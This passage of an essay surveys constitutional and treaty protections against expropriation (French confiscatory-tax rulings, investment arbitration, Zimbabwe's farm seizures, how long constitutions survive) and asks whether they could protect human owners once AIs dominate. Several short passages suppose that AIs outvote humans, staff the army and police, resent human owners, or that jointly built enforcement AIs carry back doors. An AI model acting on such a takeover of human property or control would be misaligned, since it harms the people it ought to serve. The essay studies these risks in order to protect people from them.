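France's limit is vaguer, but it has stopped more taxes. Since 2005 the Constitutional Council has held that a tax must not be confiscatory or place an excessive burden on one group of taxpayers. Dyevre writes in *75% Millionaire Tax Rate Ruled Unconstitutional* that the idea seems to have come from the 1995 German ruling.

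In 2012 President François Hollande's government passed a 75% tax on earnings above €1 million. France's Constitutional Council struck it down on 29 December because it treated households unequally. A household with one earner just above €1 million would have paid the tax, but a couple earning €999,000 each would not. The council did not decide whether 75% was too high.

In the same decision, the council did reject other rates as confiscatory. CMS's *L'impôt confiscatoire au sens de la décision du Conseil constitutionnel*, a law firm's analysis, lists them: about 75% on the top slice of certain executive pensions, and 68.2% on gains from share options. Yet the council upheld a 75.5% tax on anonymously held bonds, perhaps because the state has a constitutional interest in fighting tax evasion. CMS concludes there is no fixed threshold. A combined rate of 64.5% on ordinary capital income was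 acceptable. At that rate, the owner of a bond paying 4% keeps 1.4%, so even 2% inflation would reduce the real value of the capital.

Hollande's government then charged the tax to employers. The rate was 50% on pay above €1 million, on top of about 25% in social contributions. The council upheld the tax in 2013. The judges compared the taxes with the employer's total cost, including the taxes themselves. An employer who pays 75 in tax on 100 of salary spends 175 in total, so by this method the rate is 43%. The tax's limits also helped, since it applied to only two years' pay and could not exceed 5% of a firm's turnover.

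The 2013 decision helped landowners more. Parliament had wanted to tax gains on building land without any allowance for inflation, no matter how long the owner had held it. The council struck this down because such a tax was not based on what the owner could afford. It had been less strict in 1997, when it let the government tax companies' capital gains at the ordinary rate however long they had owned the assets.

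Dyevre notes that some people suspected Hollande had promised the 75% tax because he trusted the council to block it. Politicians who rely on judges in this way may promise voters harsher taxes than they themselves want, and owners could suffer if the judges later retreat, as the German court did.

### Backdated laws

The French constitution forbids retroactive laws only when they impose penalties. A retroactive tax must serve a sufficient public interest, and the Conseil constitutionnel has refused to recognise any general right to rely on existing rules. In 1998 it objected when the government tried to raise a levy on drug companies for 1995, which they had already paid. But in 2013 it let new limits on interest deductions apply to company accounts closed on or after 25 September, the day the government presented the bill. Otherwise firms could have rearranged their affairs while parliament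 debated it.

Germany gives somewhat better protection to people who have already signed a contract. In one case, a new law taxed severance payments more heavily, which cost the workers who sued between roughly 5,000 and 62,000 marks each. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled partly in their favour in 2010, protecting payments agreed before the bill reached parliament.

These rules do little for an owner when a law changes only future payments under an old contract, as Britain's proposed cap on ground rents would. A freeholder who has granted a 999-year lease still has almost all of the rent to collect.

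### Treaties enforced from outside

Foreign investors can often avoid the courts of the country that takes their property. In more than 2,000 investment treaties, governments promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation. An investor can bring a claim before an international tribunal, usually of three arbitrators. If the tribunal awards compensation and the country doesn't pay, the investor can ask courts elsewhere to seize the country's commercial assets.

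Most treaties also cover indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps title but loses substantially all of the investment's value or control over it. Metalclad, an American company, built a waste site in Mexico with federal permits. The town refused a building permit, and the state governor later made the area a nature reserve for rare cactuses. In 2000 a tribunal awarded the company $16.7 million. Tribunals can also find that a series of small measures amounts to expropriation even if no single measure would, as happened in Siemens's case against Argentina in 2007. Few constitutional courts protect owners as directly against gradual loss.

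In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), another dispute over a waste site, the tribunal took into account that foreign investors can't vote for the officials whose decisions affect them. The European Court of Human Rights had made a similar point in the Duke of Westminster's case. Human owners outvoted by AIs could make the same argument.

But tribunals leave governments a lot of freedom. In 2016 Philip Morris lost its claim against Uruguay over health warnings that covered 80% of cigarette packets. In 2012 a tribunal held that Ecuador had not expropriated an oil company by taking 99% of its revenue above a reference price, because the business could still earn a return.

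Governments can also leave the treaties. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from the main arbitration convention between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador later rejoined. India began cancelling dozens of treaties in 2016, and the European Union left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2025. Many treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten or twenty years after a withdrawal. But in 2020, 23 EU governments agreed to end the treaties among themselves and cancelled this extra protection without giving the investors it covered a say.

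### Zimbabwe's white farmers

White farmers in Zimbabwe had nearly all of these protections. The constitution that Britain negotiated before independence in 1980 reserved 20 of the 100 lower-house seats for white voters for seven years. It also required the government to pay promptly and adequately for land it took, and for ten years parliament could weaken that clause only by a unanimous vote.

Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987 and made compulsory purchase easier once the ten years had passed. From 2000, government supporters occupied white-owned farms, often violently, and the state took most of them. A constitutional amendment in 2005 barred the owners from challenging this in court. A regional tribunal ruled for the farmers in 2008, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and in 2010 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal. Dutch farmers won about €8 million under an investment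 treaty in 2009 and then struggled for years to collect it.

The new majority had a strong grievance, since colonial governments had taken much of this land from Africans. The protections still gave the farmers about twenty years, and those who sold in that time were paid something for their land. Human owners could also use such a delay to sell, but they would need safer assets to buy with the proceeds.

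Foreign courts helped the Dutch farmers because Zimbabwe did not control them. If AIs ran every government, humans would have no outside power to appeal to. A country that stayed under human control could help only while the others still wanted its trade or feared its army.

### Do written rights change what governments do?

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether constitutional rights improve how governments treat people across many countries, partly by comparing governments' behaviour before and after they added a right to the constitution. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, they explain that rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion were linked to better treatment. They found no clear link for rights to free speech, free movement, education and healthcare, or for bans on torture.

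They think organisations explain the difference. People who want to punish a government for violating a right must first agree that it has done so, and then trust one another to act. A union or church can arrange both and has its own reasons to resist. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), an earlier article by the same scholars, tested this idea on six political rights. Countries that adopt a right may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the comparisons can't prove that the text itself had an effect.

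Owning a house doesn't require an organisation, so on this theory a property clause would be fairly weak by itself. But owners can organise, as German savers and California's billionaires did. Human owners would have a better chance if they held their assets through large pension funds or associations with lawyers and members, provided the AIs running these bodies were loyal to the owners. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government but can't stop it.

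Voigt and Gutmann (2013) found in *Turning cheap talk into economic growth* that a constitutional right to property raised economic growth only where judges were independent enough to enforce it. Judges need independence in practice, since *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (2014) found that formal guarantees of it are not systematically related to growth.

Economic growth is an imperfect measure of whether weak owners keep their property. An economy in which AIs trusted the courts could grow very fast even if those courts failed to protect human property. Judicial independence from the government would not be enough to protect human owners if the judges shared the interests of AI firms.

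### How long protections last

Only half of all national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. Wars and other crises destabilise them, and an ambitious president or prime minister is a principal threat, according to their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007). Constitutions in western Europe have lasted longer, about 77 years on average.

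If a protection has a constant chance *p* of repeal each year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A half-life of nineteen years corresponds to a yearly chance of repeal of about 3.6%.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 3.6% | 48% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton counted 14 constitutions out of about 900 that had lasted 100 years, though many of the others are still too young to have done so. These figures may overstate the danger to owners, because a new constitution often copies the old property clause. But India removed its property clause without replacing its constitution.

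Owners who need several protections at once are less likely to keep them all. If each of the five in the first table had a 1% yearly chance of repeal, and the repeals were independent, the probability that all five would survive a century would be 0.7%. In practice, repeals would probably tend to happen together, which would make it more likely that all five survive.

Faster politics could shorten these periods. If AIs debated, campaigned and legislated ten times as fast, and the risk of losing a protection rose in proportion, a protection with a 1% yearly risk today would have a 37% chance of lasting ten years. At a hundred times the speed, it would have a 37% chance of lasting one year. To have a 90% chance of lasting an eighty-year lifetime at that speed, a protection would need a yearly risk today of about 1 in 76,000.

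The risk might not rise that much. Elections could still be held on their usual schedule, and AIs might prevent some of the wars and crises that bring constitutions down. If the yearly risk instead started at 1% and halved every decade, the protection would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever. Safeguards would therefore help human owners most in the first few decades, provided the institutions that emerge from that period are more stable.

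Entrenching property rights in a constitution can lower the risk of expropriation but not remove it. Ginsburg and Melton argue that Norway's constitution has lasted because it is easy to change, and that people eventually replace a text that is too rigid. A property clause that nobody could amend might last only until a majority replaced the whole constitution.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a world with digital minds that get far more well-being out of resources than people can. Humans would receive 0.01% of all resources and the digital minds would receive the rest. This would produce almost as much total well-being as giving the minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

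If the economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would equal today's entire economy, and if it grew a million-fold, 0.01% would be a hundred times that. The 90% figure is harder to justify. If people valued every tenfold increase in wealth equally, keeping only 0.01% would mean losing the value of four such increases. The economy would have to grow tenfold forty times for that loss to be only 10% of the total. Far less growth would be enough if people stopped caring about extra wealth once they had health, long life and comfort.

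In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. Another is around 10% for present-day humanity as a whole, though they consider the case for it weaker.

Keeping the human share of wealth fixed also requires regular transfers. If AI wealth grew by 8% a year and human wealth by 4%, AIs would have to give humans about 0.0004% of all wealth each year to keep the human share at 0.01%. This would cost AIs very little, but somebody would have to measure total wealth, bill the AIs and collect the payments.

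Shulman and Bostrom accept that such an arrangement is hard to keep stable. They compare the task to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family. The royal family is doing well, but by 2018 poaching had reduced the northern white rhino population to two.

India's princes are a closer comparison. When they gave up their states in the late 1940s, the government promised them yearly tax-free payments, and the constitution guaranteed these "privy purses". By 1970 they cost well under 1% of the central government's spending, but many voters disliked paying hereditary rulers for doing nothing. That year an amendment to abolish the payments failed in the upper house by a single vote. The government then tried to withdraw recognition from the princes by presidential order, and the supreme court stopped it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won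 a landslide in 1971 and passed the amendment that December. AIs could come to see human owners the way those voters saw the princes.

### Votes for humans only

If the law allowed only humans to vote, AIs could not repeal these protections through elections. Such a rule needs no index or yearly transfer, and humans would notice at once if somebody tried to change it. Humans could also use their votes to repair other protections that fail.

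Voting protects owners only if officials count the votes and carry out the result. Indigenous Fijians own most of Fiji's land under laws that forbid them to sell it, and these protections have lasted since colonial times. In 1987 Fijians elected a government that relied heavily on the votes of citizens of Indian descent. The army, which was overwhelmingly indigenous, overthrew it within weeks, partly in the name of protecting the land. The coup seriously wronged the voters, and it also showed that the army could enforce the owners' claims. If AIs staffed the army and the police, human voters would have no such force behind them.

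### AIs bound to keep the promise

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that legal protections could be enforced by "treaty bots", AIs designed to uphold a treaty or constitution permanently, including the rights of a minority. Every court and police unit could run a copy of the same bot, and its commitment would not fade the way a human institution's might. The same technique could also keep a tyrant in power for ever.

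The less capable side could design the treaty bot and the more capable side could inspect it, to avoid the back doors that Assadi fears in jointly built AIs. Humans would be the less capable side, so this works only while they can still design an AI strong enough to enforce the treaty. The bot would also have to stay strong enough. One built today might be far too weak to restrain the AIs that exist in thirty years, and if AIs upgraded it, humans would have to trust the upgrade.

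Humans may lose the ability to build such an enforcer if they wait, but rushing may bind them to a bad rule. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. A treaty bot could guarantee each person a fixed list of assets, and its makers might later find that the list omitted the one resource people needed.
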